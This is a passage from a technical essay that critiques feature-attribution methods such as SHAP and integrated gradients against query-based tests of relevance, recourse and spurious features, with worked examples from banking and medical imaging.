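The model's Lipschitz constant is 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 for every $x_2$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant at $(1,1)$ for any tolerance below 0.2. With a uniform baseline, the SHAP scores there are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. The gradient is $-0.2$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which ranks the features correctly. The model's slope and curvature are both gentle, so it is simple in the sense that makes gradients informative, but SHAP still ranks its two features in the wrong order.

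### Changing what SHAP averages

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes keeping Shapley's averaging formula but replacing $v(S)$, the average output when the features in $S$ are fixed. It gives several replacements that correct some or all of the faults, and a simple modification of the SHAP software that corrects some of them.

One natural replacement is the probability that the output stays the same when the features in $S$ are fixed and the rest vary. For the classifier above, this probability is $\tfrac12$ with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, $\tfrac12$ with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The scores are then $\tfrac12$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and they no longer depend on how the classes are numbered. For a yes/no classifier, however, this replacement gives the ordinary SHAP scores, possibly with the signs reversed, so the counterexamples with yes/no functions still apply.

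A stricter replacement removes them:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The scores for the classifier become 1 and 0. In general, a feature now has a positive score exactly when it is relevant. If adding a feature makes an insufficient set $S$ sufficient, then every minimal sufficient set inside the enlarged set contains that feature, so the feature is relevant. Conversely, if a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, adding it to the rest of that set raises $v$ from 0 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers $v$, so no negative contribution offsets this gain, and the score is positive.

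These scores are never negative, so they can't show whether the output would rise or fall. In the earlier pair of one-feature models, one rising and one falling near $x = 0.1$, the feature gets a score of 1 in both. It would also get 1 in a model that is flat over a wide region around the input and changes only outside it. Testing whether a set of features is sufficient also requires checking every combination of values the other features could take, which is hard for a large network.

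### Possible inputs and likely ones

Relevance depends on every possible input, including those that never occur, while SHAP depends on how common inputs are in the baseline. Much of the disagreement between them comes from this difference. In the classifier with three classes, suppose that $x_2 = 1$ for 90% of the baseline instead of half, with $x_1$ still evenly split. The SHAP scores at $(1,1)$ become $-0.8$ for $x_1$ and $0.2$ for $x_2$, so the relevant feature now has the larger absolute score. The logical analysis does not change. The theorems of Létoffé and colleagues assume uniform and independent features, and they show that there are arbitrarily many bad cases, but not that such cases are common among trained models on real data.

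*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) also finds that Shapley values and LIME do not reliably identify locally important features. This holds even when the scores are exact and the features are independent, so approximation errors and correlations cannot explain it.

Relevance has the opposite weakness. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have a good credit history and at most 500 open accounts, and rejects everyone else. No real applicant has 500 accounts. For an applicant with a good history and three accounts, her history alone doesn't guarantee approval, because the number of accounts could in principle be 501. The only minimal sufficient set contains both features, so the strict version of SHAP gives each a score of $\tfrac12$. Ordinary SHAP, with the bank's past applicants as the baseline, gives all the credit to her history and a score of zero to the number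 of accounts. An engineer who must be certain how the model treats any application, including a corrupted or fraudulent one, needs to know about the 500-account rule, but the applicant doesn't, since opening a fourth account wouldn't affect the decision.

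## How many model queries would answer the question directly?

A bank customer who wants to know how a pay rise from 40,000 to 43,000 would change the model's output doesn't need an attribution if someone can run the model for her at the higher income. That takes one query, meaning one evaluation of the model at an input the user chooses.

A hospital that suspects its model relies on a watermark faces the harder question of whether any change to those pixels, within some range, would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough queries can answer this too if the model has a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change. The impossibility results for SHAP and integrated gradients hold even with such a limit. But the paper underestimates the number of queries needed, and the error becomes serious when several features change together.

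### One feature

Suppose that a feature may rise by any amount up to $\delta$, and let $h$ be the change in the output compared with its value at $x$. As in the spurious-feature task, the user asks whether $h$ is zero throughout the range or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. The test evaluates the model at $n$ random points in the range and calls the feature relevant if $h$ differs from zero at any of them. (The main text of the paper describes a cut-off of $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. The appendix uses zero, and the formula needs it.)

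If the feature has no effect, the test never finds a change, so its specificity is 1. For the sensitivity, suppose that $h$ reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point $t^*$. With a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the change can't fall back to zero within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$, so $h$ differs from zero on a stretch of length $2\varepsilon/L$ around $t^*$. A random point lands in that stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and the test fails only if all $n$ points miss it. This gives the formula in Theorem 5.1:

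$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

In the paper's example, $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so a query at a random point detects the change with probability 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The proof doesn't account for the ends of the range. If the output changes most at the far end, half of the stretch lies outside the range, and the probability that a single query detects the change drops to 0.2. Five queries then detect it only 67% of the time, and reaching 90% takes 11.

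Random points are also a poor choice, because three fixed points are certain to reveal the change. With queries at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, every point in it is within 0.0084 of a query, which is less than $\varepsilon/L = 0.01$.

### Ten features at once

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the test to $p$ features in Theorem D.1. They define $L$ so that the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one feature. The range is now a cube with sides of length $\delta$, and the stretch around $t^*$ becomes a smaller cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$. A random point falls in the smaller cube with probability $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$, so they arrive at

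$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n.$$

For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, $0.4^{10}$ is about 0.0001, so a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22,000 queries. The paper says that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity over 90%, but its formula gives 88% for 20,000.

The problem at the ends of the range is much worse here, because a cube around a corner of the region loses half its width in every direction. The probability that a random query lands in the cube falls to $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. A 90% chance of finding the change then takes about 22.5 million random queries, and 22,000 would find it only 0.2% of the time. A grid with three values per feature has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points and always detects the change.

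The table gives the number of queries for other numbers of features, with $L$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ unchanged. The middle columns are for a sensitivity of 90%.

| Features changed together | Paper's formula | Random points, change in a corner | Grid, certain to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,195 | 243 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22.5 million | 59,049 |
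| 20 | 209 million | 220 trillion | 3.5 billion |

A change hidden in a corner may sound contrived, but a watermark detector could easily behave that way. Let $u_j$ be the rise in pixel $j$, and consider

$$h(u) = \max\big(0,\ \min_j u_j - 0.04\big).$$

This model's output changes only if all ten pixels brighten by more than 0.04. The model satisfies the Lipschitz limit, and its output changes by 0.01 when every pixel brightens by 0.05. Random sampling almost never finds this change, but an engineer who suspects a watermark would find it with one query by brightening all the pixels together.

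### Why no test can be much cheaper

Theorem D.2 gives a lower bound on the number of queries. Its proof divides the region into separate boxes and considers one model for each box, which is flat everywhere except for a pyramid of height $\varepsilon$ inside that box. A test that makes no query in the box sees exactly what it would see if the model were flat. With $n$ queries, there must be some box that the test enters with a probability of at most $n$ divided by the number of boxes. It follows that

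$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1 + \frac{n}{\lfloor L\delta/(2\varepsilon) \rfloor^p},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, $L\delta/(2\varepsilon)$ is 2.5, which rounds down to 2, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ boxes. A test with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 90% therefore needs at least 922 queries.

The true minimum is much higher. Only the tip of each pyramid has to lie inside the region, so three fit along each feature, with tips at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. That makes 59,049 boxes, and the same argument gives a minimum of 53,145 queries. So no test with perfect specificity can achieve what the paper claims for 20,000 queries. A test that picks 53,145 different grid points at random reaches 90%, so the grid is the best possible design for this example.

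The bound also covers tests that receive the gradient at each query and choose the next point based on earlier results. Each model has zero gradient outside its box, like the flat model.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features because each extra feature multiplies the number of boxes. The same problem arises in optimisation, when searching for the highest value of an unknown function. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) uses a similar bump to bound the number of evaluations needed for a Lipschitz function, and concludes that the optimal algorithm is "essentially a dumb type of grid search".

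Very small changes are an exception. The grid needs $\lfloor L\delta/(2\varepsilon) \rfloor + 1$ values per feature. If $\delta$ were 0.019 instead of 0.05, the grid would need only one value per feature, so a single query at the centre of the region would be enough for any number of features. If $\delta$ were below 0.01, the Lipschitz limit alone would rule out a change of 0.01. But $L$ tends to grow with the number of features. For example, if a model adds up $p$ features, each with slope $s$, then $L$ is $ps$.

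### Images and text

A watermark of 100 pixels would need a grid of $3^{100}$ points, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, so the guarantee is unattainable in practice for most questions about groups of pixels.

Testing every pixel separately is still feasible. At three queries each, the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture take about 150,000 queries. But these tests would miss the watermark detector above, because even brightening any nine of its pixels leaves the output unchanged.

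The Lipschitz constant is of little use for text, because a word is either present or absent and can't be changed slightly. Testing whether hiding one particular phrase changes the output takes a single query, but testing every combination of words in a 100-word text takes $2^{100}$ queries, about $10^{30}$.

### Structure that lowers the cost

The exponent in the optimisation result is the dimension of the set of inputs being searched, which can be far smaller than the number of features. If a hospital has a copy of the image without the watermark, it can fade the watermark out gradually and treat the fade as one feature, however many pixels it covers. Suppose the fade level runs from 0 to 1 and the output never changes faster than the fade level. Then 51 evenly spaced queries will reveal any change of 0.01. This method requires knowing which pixels to group together.

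The limit on curvature that made the gradient useful for a single feature also helps with several, because it excludes the pyramids in the lower bound, whose slope changes abruptly at their edges. Suppose the output stays within $\beta d^2/2$ of the straight-line prediction from the gradient at $x$ whenever no feature moves by more than $d$. With $\beta = 2$ and $d = 0.05$, that margin is 0.0025. If the largest predicted change in the region is below 0.0075, no change reaches 0.01, and if it is above 0.0125, some change does. One gradient therefore settles the question for any number of features, unless the largest predicted change falls between those two values. The watermark detector breaks the assumption because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

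Attributions can also suggest which points to query. *XAudit* (2022) studies audits in which the auditor receives explanations along with the model's outputs. In its experiments, every type of explanation greatly reduced the average number of queries, but the worst-case number remained high. A change that a query finds is real no matter how the auditor chose the point, so an attribution that highlights the wrong features can waste queries but can't cause a false alarm.

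### Averages are cheap

The number of queries grows exponentially when the question covers every possible change. Estimating an average over the possible changes takes far fewer queries. For recourse, Bilodeau and colleagues compare the average output when the features rise with the average when they fall. In the ten-feature example, raising every feature by at most 0.05 and lowering every feature by at most 0.05 give outputs that differ by at most 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, 738 random pairs of such outputs estimate the average difference to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The same number of pairs would be enough for 10,000 features if $L$ stayed the same. As with a single feature, the average can mislead a customer who has one particular change in mind.

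Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, make the same trade for explanations that keep the most important parts of an input and hide the rest. In one example, an image model classified a photograph as a loggerhead turtle when shown only the parts LIME picked, but as a coral reef when shown three more. Checking every way of adding a few parts takes far too many queries, so they use random samples to estimate the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged. The number of samples depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence. If 299 random additions all preserve the prediction, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions would change it, though that 1% could include the addition that matters.

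Testing whether raising features ever lowers the output involves a similar compromise. *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, 2024) gives a test that checks the slope at random inputs in random upward directions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows with the square root of the number of features, so 100 times as many features need about ten times as many queries. If the model has limited curvature, two ordinary evaluations can replace each slope check. The test is only guaranteed to detect models whose root-mean-square distance from every never-decreasing function exceeds a chosen amount. A dip of 0.01 in the corner of the ten-feature region puts a model at most 0.000004 from such a function, so the test would usually miss it.

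*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for the largest cube around an input within which an explanation stays accurate. The method queries points inside a cube, then shrinks the cube if the explanation fails at any of them and enlarges it otherwise. With uniform sampling, the chance of missing a failure is at most $e^{-QF}$, where $Q$ is the number of queries and $F$ is the share of the cube where the explanation is almost as bad as at its worst point. For a failure confined to a corner, $F$ can be as small as the one in ten million above. The method estimates $F$ from the sampled points, so the estimate can't account for a failure that all of them missed.

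They report good results on artificial models with up to 10,000 features. With 100 features, uniform sampling came close to the right cube using only ten queries per cube. This is hard to reconcile with the setup. Near the input, the model appears to be the sum of its features, and the explanation three quarters of that sum. In a cube twice the right width, such an explanation fails only near two opposite corners, where a random point would almost never land.

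### What the user must know

A user who finds a change in the model's output needs no assumptions, but if she finds none, her conclusion depends on the Lipschitz constant. If the true constant in the ten-feature example is 2 instead of 1, she must test six values per feature to be certain, which raises the grid from 59,049 points to about 60 million. The constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so the usual remedy, described by Jin and colleagues, is to average the model's outputs over many altered copies of the input. The averaged model has a known constant, but it tends to be less accurate, and the guarantee applies to it instead of the original.

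The user also needs to decide how much change to tolerate, since trained networks are rarely exactly flat. If she ignores changes up to 0.005 but wants to detect changes of 0.01, each query covers half the distance in every direction, and the grid again grows to about 60 million points.

Some of the queried inputs may be impossible. If a bank's model uses income, debt and the ratio between them, nobody's income can rise while the other two stay fixed. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes the pictures that the anchors method produces by superimposing pixels from one image on others as "completely unrealistic". A change that appears only on such inputs, like the bank's rule about 500 accounts, may not matter in practice.

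All these methods require permission to query the model, which customers and outside auditors often lack. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse an auditor who sees only the decisions and explanations that a random sample of people received. To check an explanation that describes the model near one person, the auditor needs other people from the same neighbourhood, meaning people with similar features. The required sample therefore grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in that neighbourhood. They construct an example with $p$ features in which an explanation based on a linear approximation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its neighbourhood or cover at most $3^{1-p}$ of the data, which is one person in 19,683 when there are ten features. Their analysis excludes SHAP because it isn't clear which neighbourhood its scores describe.

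## Can an attribution be built for a stated task?

A user who can run the model has little need for an attribution to learn the effect of one change. But many users can't run it, and others face more possible changes than they could test. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that these users first define their task concretely and then look for a method that directly optimises it. Some image methods already take a similar approach. Fong and Vedaldi's method learns a blurring mask that changes the classifier's output, and the method of Petsiuk and colleagues uses randomly generated masks to find which changes to the image move the output most. Bilodeau and colleagues report that such methods did better than SHAP and integrated gradients (IG) on many tasks, but that nobody had worked out mathematically when they are reliable.

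A user can also adapt the familiar methods to her task by choosing which other inputs each method compares the input with.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as versions of one procedure. Each method replaces the model $f$ with a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, and reports the weights of $g$ as the scores. To find $g$, the method looks at a set of altered copies of the input $x$ and picks the simple model with the smallest average error on them:

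$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models, $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is its distribution, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ differ, either in their outputs or in their slopes. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

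| Method | Inputs on which $g$ imitates $f$ | What $g$ matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to $x$ | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from zero to $x$ | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line nearest to $x$ | Slopes |
| LIME | $x$ with random features set to zero | Outputs |
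| KernelSHAP | The same, with the weights of the Shapley formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | $x$ with one feature at a time set to zero | Outputs |

Unsurprisingly, the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The bank customer who earns 40,000 and may get a raise of 3,000 can pick a neighbourhood to suit her question. Write $f(t)$ for the model's output at an income of $t$ thousand with her other features fixed, and spread the altered incomes evenly between 40 and 43. Matching slopes on this neighbourhood gives the weight

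$$w = \frac13\int_{40}^{43} f'(t)\,dt = \frac{f(43) - f(40)}{3}.$$

Three times this weight equals the effect of her raise, as long as $f$ is continuous. The weight doesn't depend on the model's output for anyone earning less than 40,000 or more than 43,000.

A neighbourhood that only roughly fits the question can mislead her. Suppose that the output between 35,000 and 45,000 is $c + u - 0.072u^3$, where $u$ is the difference from 40,000 in thousands. A raise of 3,000 then adds 1.06 points. If she spreads the incomes over the whole range from 35,000 to 45,000, matching slopes gives a weight of $-0.8$ and matching outputs gives $-0.08$. Both have the wrong sign for her raise, and they differ from each other by a factor of ten although they use the same incomes. (With Gaussian noise the two losses agree on average. Han and colleagues recall an earlier proof that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge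 to the same explanation.)

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which rules out a single best explanation for every neighbourhood. Let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model achieves over all inputs. However well an explanation $g^*$ fits on its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof is one step long. Since $g^*$ is itself one of the simple models, its worst error over all inputs can't be smaller than the minimum, so some input has an error at least that large, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do. For the model $x(4-x)$ between 0 and 4, for instance, every straight line is off by at least 2 somewhere. The tangent at $x = 3$ is perfect at that point and off by 9 at $x = 0$.

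This is a much weaker statement than the main impossibility theorem. The failure may occur far from the input, where the user never meant to apply the explanation, and if the model is linear then $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and there is no failure. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, under their own theorem, SHAP and IG fail in the interval the user asks about.

### Does recovering a linear model help?

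Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a test called model recovery. If the model is linear, the method should be able to return its weights. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues repair IG by leaving out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

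The repaired version passes the test, but the impossibility theorem still applies to it. The user knows the input and the baseline, so she could divide each feature's IG score by the distance between its two values herself. Any rule for interpreting the repaired scores is therefore also a rule for interpreting the original ones, except when a feature has the same value in both and the distance is zero. Model recovery tests a method only on linear models, which were not a problem for SHAP and IG, so it is more useful for ruling out methods than for justifying trust in one.

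For features that are either on or off, such as the eligibility criteria of a clinical trial, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods suits features with several separate values, because masking tests only two values of each feature. For example, the model $\sin(\pi t)$ outputs 0 both at $t = 1$ and when the feature is masked to $t = 0$, so a masking method can't detect that the model uses the feature.

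Their experiments show that the best method depends on the neighbourhood, that is, on how the input is altered. They trained networks to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and repayment from 24 facts about a credit applicant. For 100 test inputs, they altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how far the prediction moved. It should move very little if a method has correctly found the unimportant features. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. A benchmark that blanks out parts of an image is therefore poor evidence about which method to use for small changes.

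### Choosing the baseline

SHAP and IG leave the user a second way in, through the baseline. Take the customer's present situation as the input $x$ and the same customer with an income of 43,000 as the baseline $x'$, so that only income differs. SHAP and IG both give zero to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, so by completeness income must take the whole difference:

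$$\phi_{\text{income}} = f(x) - f(x').$$

This is the effect of the raise with the sign reversed, so a helpful raise gives a negative score. (Completeness isn't enough by itself. A method that always divided the difference equally among the features would be complete too, and would give income only a fraction of it.)

The main theorem applies only if part of the baseline lies outside the interval the user asks about. If her income is 40,000 and the baseline is 43,000, the theorem doesn't apply when she asks about incomes within 5,000 of her own, but it does when she asks about incomes within 2,000. If the model uses income only to add 10 points above 42,000, her score is $-10$. This correctly reflects the 10 points she would gain from a raise of 3,000, but it doesn't show what a raise of 1,000 would do. A baseline built this way works for only one counterfactual question, so she needs a new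 baseline for the next.

When two features change, only the total has such a clear meaning. Suppose a raise alone would add 10 points, paying off a debt alone would add 5, and doing both would add 25. With her present situation as the baseline this time, SHAP gives income 15 and debt 10. These correctly sum to 25, but the raise alone would add 10 points, not 15.

### A healthy version of the same scan

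In medicine, a natural baseline for a patient's scan is the same scan without the disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) generate such images and use them as baselines for IG. The usual all-zero baseline is especially bad when low values are the sign of disease, as they can be in a manometry recording, which charts the pressure along the gullet. The low values are close to the baseline, so IG gives almost no score to the pixels that matter most.

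They want a baseline that is a plausible image, is close to the patient's scan, and gives the classifier no evidence of the disease. A perfect baseline differs from the scan only in the set $S$ of pixels that the disease has changed. IG then gives every pixel outside $S$ a score of zero, and the scores inside $S$ add up to the difference in output between the scan and the baseline. This is like the customer's case, but with many pixels in place of one income, so only the total within $S$ is determined, not each pixel's share.

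Real baselines are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues bound the error. If $b$ is any baseline and $x^*$ the perfect one, then

$$\|\text{IG}(x; b) - \text{IG}(x; x^*)\|_2 \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\,\|x - x^*\|_2 + G\Big)\,\|b - x^*\|_2,$$

where $G$ is the steepest slope along the paths that IG follows and $L$ limits how fast the slopes change. The bound shrinks as the baseline approaches the perfect one, but the error itself need not. For the one-feature model $x(4-x)$ with a perfect baseline of 0, a baseline of 4 gives exactly the right score, because the output is 0 at both, while the much closer baseline of 1 is off by 3. The proof also needs slopes that change gradually, which excludes ReLU networks.

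The experiments used two kinds of model to generate healthy versions of the scans. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering towards a healthy image. An autoencoder compresses the scan, adjusts the compressed version until the classifier classifies it as healthy, and rebuilds the image. The table gives the percentage of total attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased.

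| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Blurred copy of the scan | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| 50 random training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72 | 88 | 61 |

The generated baselines perform best, though on chest X-rays a blurred copy does about as well. Healthy scans of other people are hardly better than random ones, so the benefit comes from the baseline showing the same patient. Even with the generated baselines, between 60% and 88% of the attribution falls outside the diseased region, so a doctor would have to ignore most of it.

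Sarpong and Commey warn that overlap with human markings measures how plausible an attribution looks, not whether it describes the model. If a classifier relied on a hospital's watermark, a correct attribution would highlight the watermark and score badly on this measure. Geiger and colleagues also ran ablation tests, which replace the highest-scoring pixels and record how far the classifier's confidence falls. They tested a map that kept only the attribution inside the diseased region, and it did not consistently do well. Either the classifier uses information outside the region, or the replaced pixels disrupt its predictions. They couldn't tell which, and decided not to use ablation tests as a measure of quality.

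A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers pasted a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so the original scan was an exact baseline for each altered one. The attribution's overlap with the object got steadily worse as they moved the baseline from the original scan to generated versions of it and then to all zeros.

None of these baselines would help the hospital that suspects a watermark. If the generated healthy scan keeps the watermark, IG gives the watermark's pixels a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on them. The hospital needs a baseline that shows the same disease without the watermark.

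### Is the score still needed?

Once the customer has chosen her baseline, her SHAP score is the difference between two outputs, which the bank could compute with two queries. IG needs a gradient at each step along the path to approximate the same number. When two known inputs differ in only one feature, the attribution adds no information beyond their two outputs. If she isn't allowed to query the model, the bank can send her the model's output at 43,000 as easily as a score.

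The case for attributions is better when the user is searching. Two queries give the total difference between a patient's scan and its healthy version, but not which part of the scan produces it. The images in these experiments have 512 by 512 pixels, so testing each pixel separately would take 262,144 queries. IG scores all of them in one run. The scores can suggest a region, and a single query can then check the suggestion by replacing that region with its healthy version. (In their ablation tests, Geiger and colleagues filled the removed pixels with averages of various kinds, not with the patient's own healthy version.)

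Researchers can also measure how well a method does at this kind of search. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. Because they know the model uses the shortcut, the test has a right answer, which human markings on a scan can't guarantee.

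### Scores as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that researchers should think of explanations the way statisticians think of summaries. An attribution summarizes a function in a short list of numbers, much as a mean summarizes a dataset in one. They define a statistic of a function as any rule that takes a model, a data distribution and an input and returns a few numbers. This covers SHAP and the gradient, and also the error rate and the nearest input with a different label. A statistic has an interpretation only if it makes some intuitive concept precise and its relation to that concept is clear.

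Nobody can strictly prove that a formal definition captures an intuitive concept, because the concept is informal, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. In a convergence argument, several independent attempts to define a concept turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. In an argument by derivation, researchers list the properties that any definition should have and prove that only one definition has them.

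Attribution methods are all meant to measure which features are important for a prediction, but they give very different results, so they can't all be formalising the same concept. The gradient does have a clear interpretation, the rate at which the output changes with a feature, so Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that these methods lack an interpretation seems too broad. The problem arises when people read that rate as the feature's importance.

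The uniqueness theorem for SHAP validly derives its scores from a list of properties. IG can also be derived from other lists of properties, and its scores differ from SHAP's. A derivation is only useful to someone whose question requires the listed properties, and the customer's question about her raise does not require completeness.

SHAP can be defended as a way to explain why a prediction differs from the average one. People do want to know this, and in a model without interactions SHAP explains it exactly. With interactions, the question determines only the total to be divided among the features, and gives no reason to prefer SHAP's way of dividing it over IG's. SHAP is right by definition if the question is instead "what is the feature's average effect over all orders of switching the features on?", but customers are unlikely to want to know that.

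Which average she has in mind also matters. A rejected customer may want to be compared with people the bank approved, not with all customers. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which IG could give most features of the same input different signs depending on whether the baseline was zeros or an average.

Even a statistic with a clear interpretation is easy to misread. Bordt and colleagues give the example of the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Scientists often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Four of the nine people in the credit card interviews made a similar mistake when they used SHAP scores to predict the effect of a change. Printing the question that the scores answer next to them would probably help some of these people.

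### What is an explanation worth to a decision?

Günther and colleagues list Hullman and colleagues among several researchers who have pointed out that the purpose of explanations is often unclear. Decision theory forces the user to name one. She lists the actions $a$ open to her, the payoff $u(a, f)$ of each action under each model, and how likely she thinks each model is. The value of an explanation $s$ is then

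$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a, f) \mid s\big]\Big] - \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a, f)\big],$$

which is the payoff she expects if she decides after seeing the explanation, minus the payoff she expects if she decides without it.

Suppose a user has either the rising or the falling model, both of which output $0.1$ at $x = 0.1$ and have a SHAP score of zero. She thinks the two equally likely, wants a higher output, and can either raise the feature to $0.2$ or leave it alone. Raising it gains $0.1$ under one model and loses $0.1$ under the other, so without further information her expected gain is zero either way. The SHAP score is the same for both models, so it doesn't help her choose. A query at $0.2$, or the gradient, would show which model she has, so she could raise the feature only when that helps, for an expected gain of $0.05$.

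This measure averages over models, while the impossibility theorem considers the worst one, so SHAP can have a positive value for a user whose likely models behave well. But she has to supply the models' probabilities, and nobody knows them for trained networks. An earlier proposal by Watson and Floridi also treats explanation as a decision problem, in which two players take turns improving a local approximation of the model. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, nobody had used it to prove how well attributions perform.

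### Writing the choices down

As a remedy, Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report every choice behind an attribution. They group the choices under five headings: the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent; the baseline; the path; the distribution of altered inputs; and the conservation rule, by which some methods pass the output back through a network's layers while keeping its total unchanged. From these they derive a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

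Three items cover the output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four more cover the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the size of the approximation error. For the last three, which concern evidence, researchers should report a sanity check (for example, whether randomising the model's weights changes the scores), at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the method's known failures in that setting.

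Their first worked example uses SHAP to explain a credit-risk model with 14 features. They name the baseline of 1,000 reference samples, state that the software computes the scores exactly, give the test results, and warn that income and the ratio of debt to income have a correlation of 0.71. Another researcher with the same model and data could reproduce the scores from this description. They suggest treating a disagreement between two methods as real only after checking that both explain the same output using the same features, baseline and value function, and that neither has a large approximation error.

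The example omits the reason for computing the scores. The first block of the checklist is about specifying the question, but no item covers what the user wants to find out. A study could satisfy all ten items and still present SHAP scores to customers who want advice on a raise, although the survey warns elsewhere against reading a score as the effect of increasing a feature by one unit. An eleventh item could require a study to state the task, what would count as a right answer, and how often the scores gave it. This would also make the faithfulness item easier to judge, because the experiments of Han and colleagues show that the choice of test can decide which method performs best.

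### Users without a question, and questions that miss the point

An engineer who is only exploring a model can usually still state a task, such as finding the features whose small changes move the output most. For a table with 20 features, she can evaluate the model at one higher and one lower value of each, which takes 41 queries including the original input, and rank the features by their actual effects. This misses features that matter only in combination or only when they change by a large amount. SHAP may well pick up some of those, and an attribution may highlight something she didn't suspect, such as a watermark. She can reasonably use SHAP for ideas if she tests each one directly, but the model may also depend on features with scores near zero, which she would have no reason to test.

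A more serious worry is that a task precise enough to test may not be the one the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues called for precise tasks, but their own definitions of recourse and of a spurious feature don't match what users want to know. If Bordt and colleagues are right that no proof can connect a formal definition to an informal concept, such mismatches will keep occurring. But a reader can find these two mistakes because the definitions are exact, which isn't possible with a bare claim that a feature is "important".

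Even $f(43{,}000) - f(40{,}000)$ leaves out part of what the customer wants to know. Her raise will lower her debt-to-income ratio, and it may come with a new job that resets her years of employment, so several features will change at once. She may apply next year, after the bank has retrained its model. And a change that improves the model's output may not make her more able to repay. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a feature's effect on a prediction from its effect in the world, which depends on causal assumptions that attribution methods don't include. The bank could evaluate its model with all the changes that usually accompany a higher income, but no score or query is useful until someone knows what those changes are.
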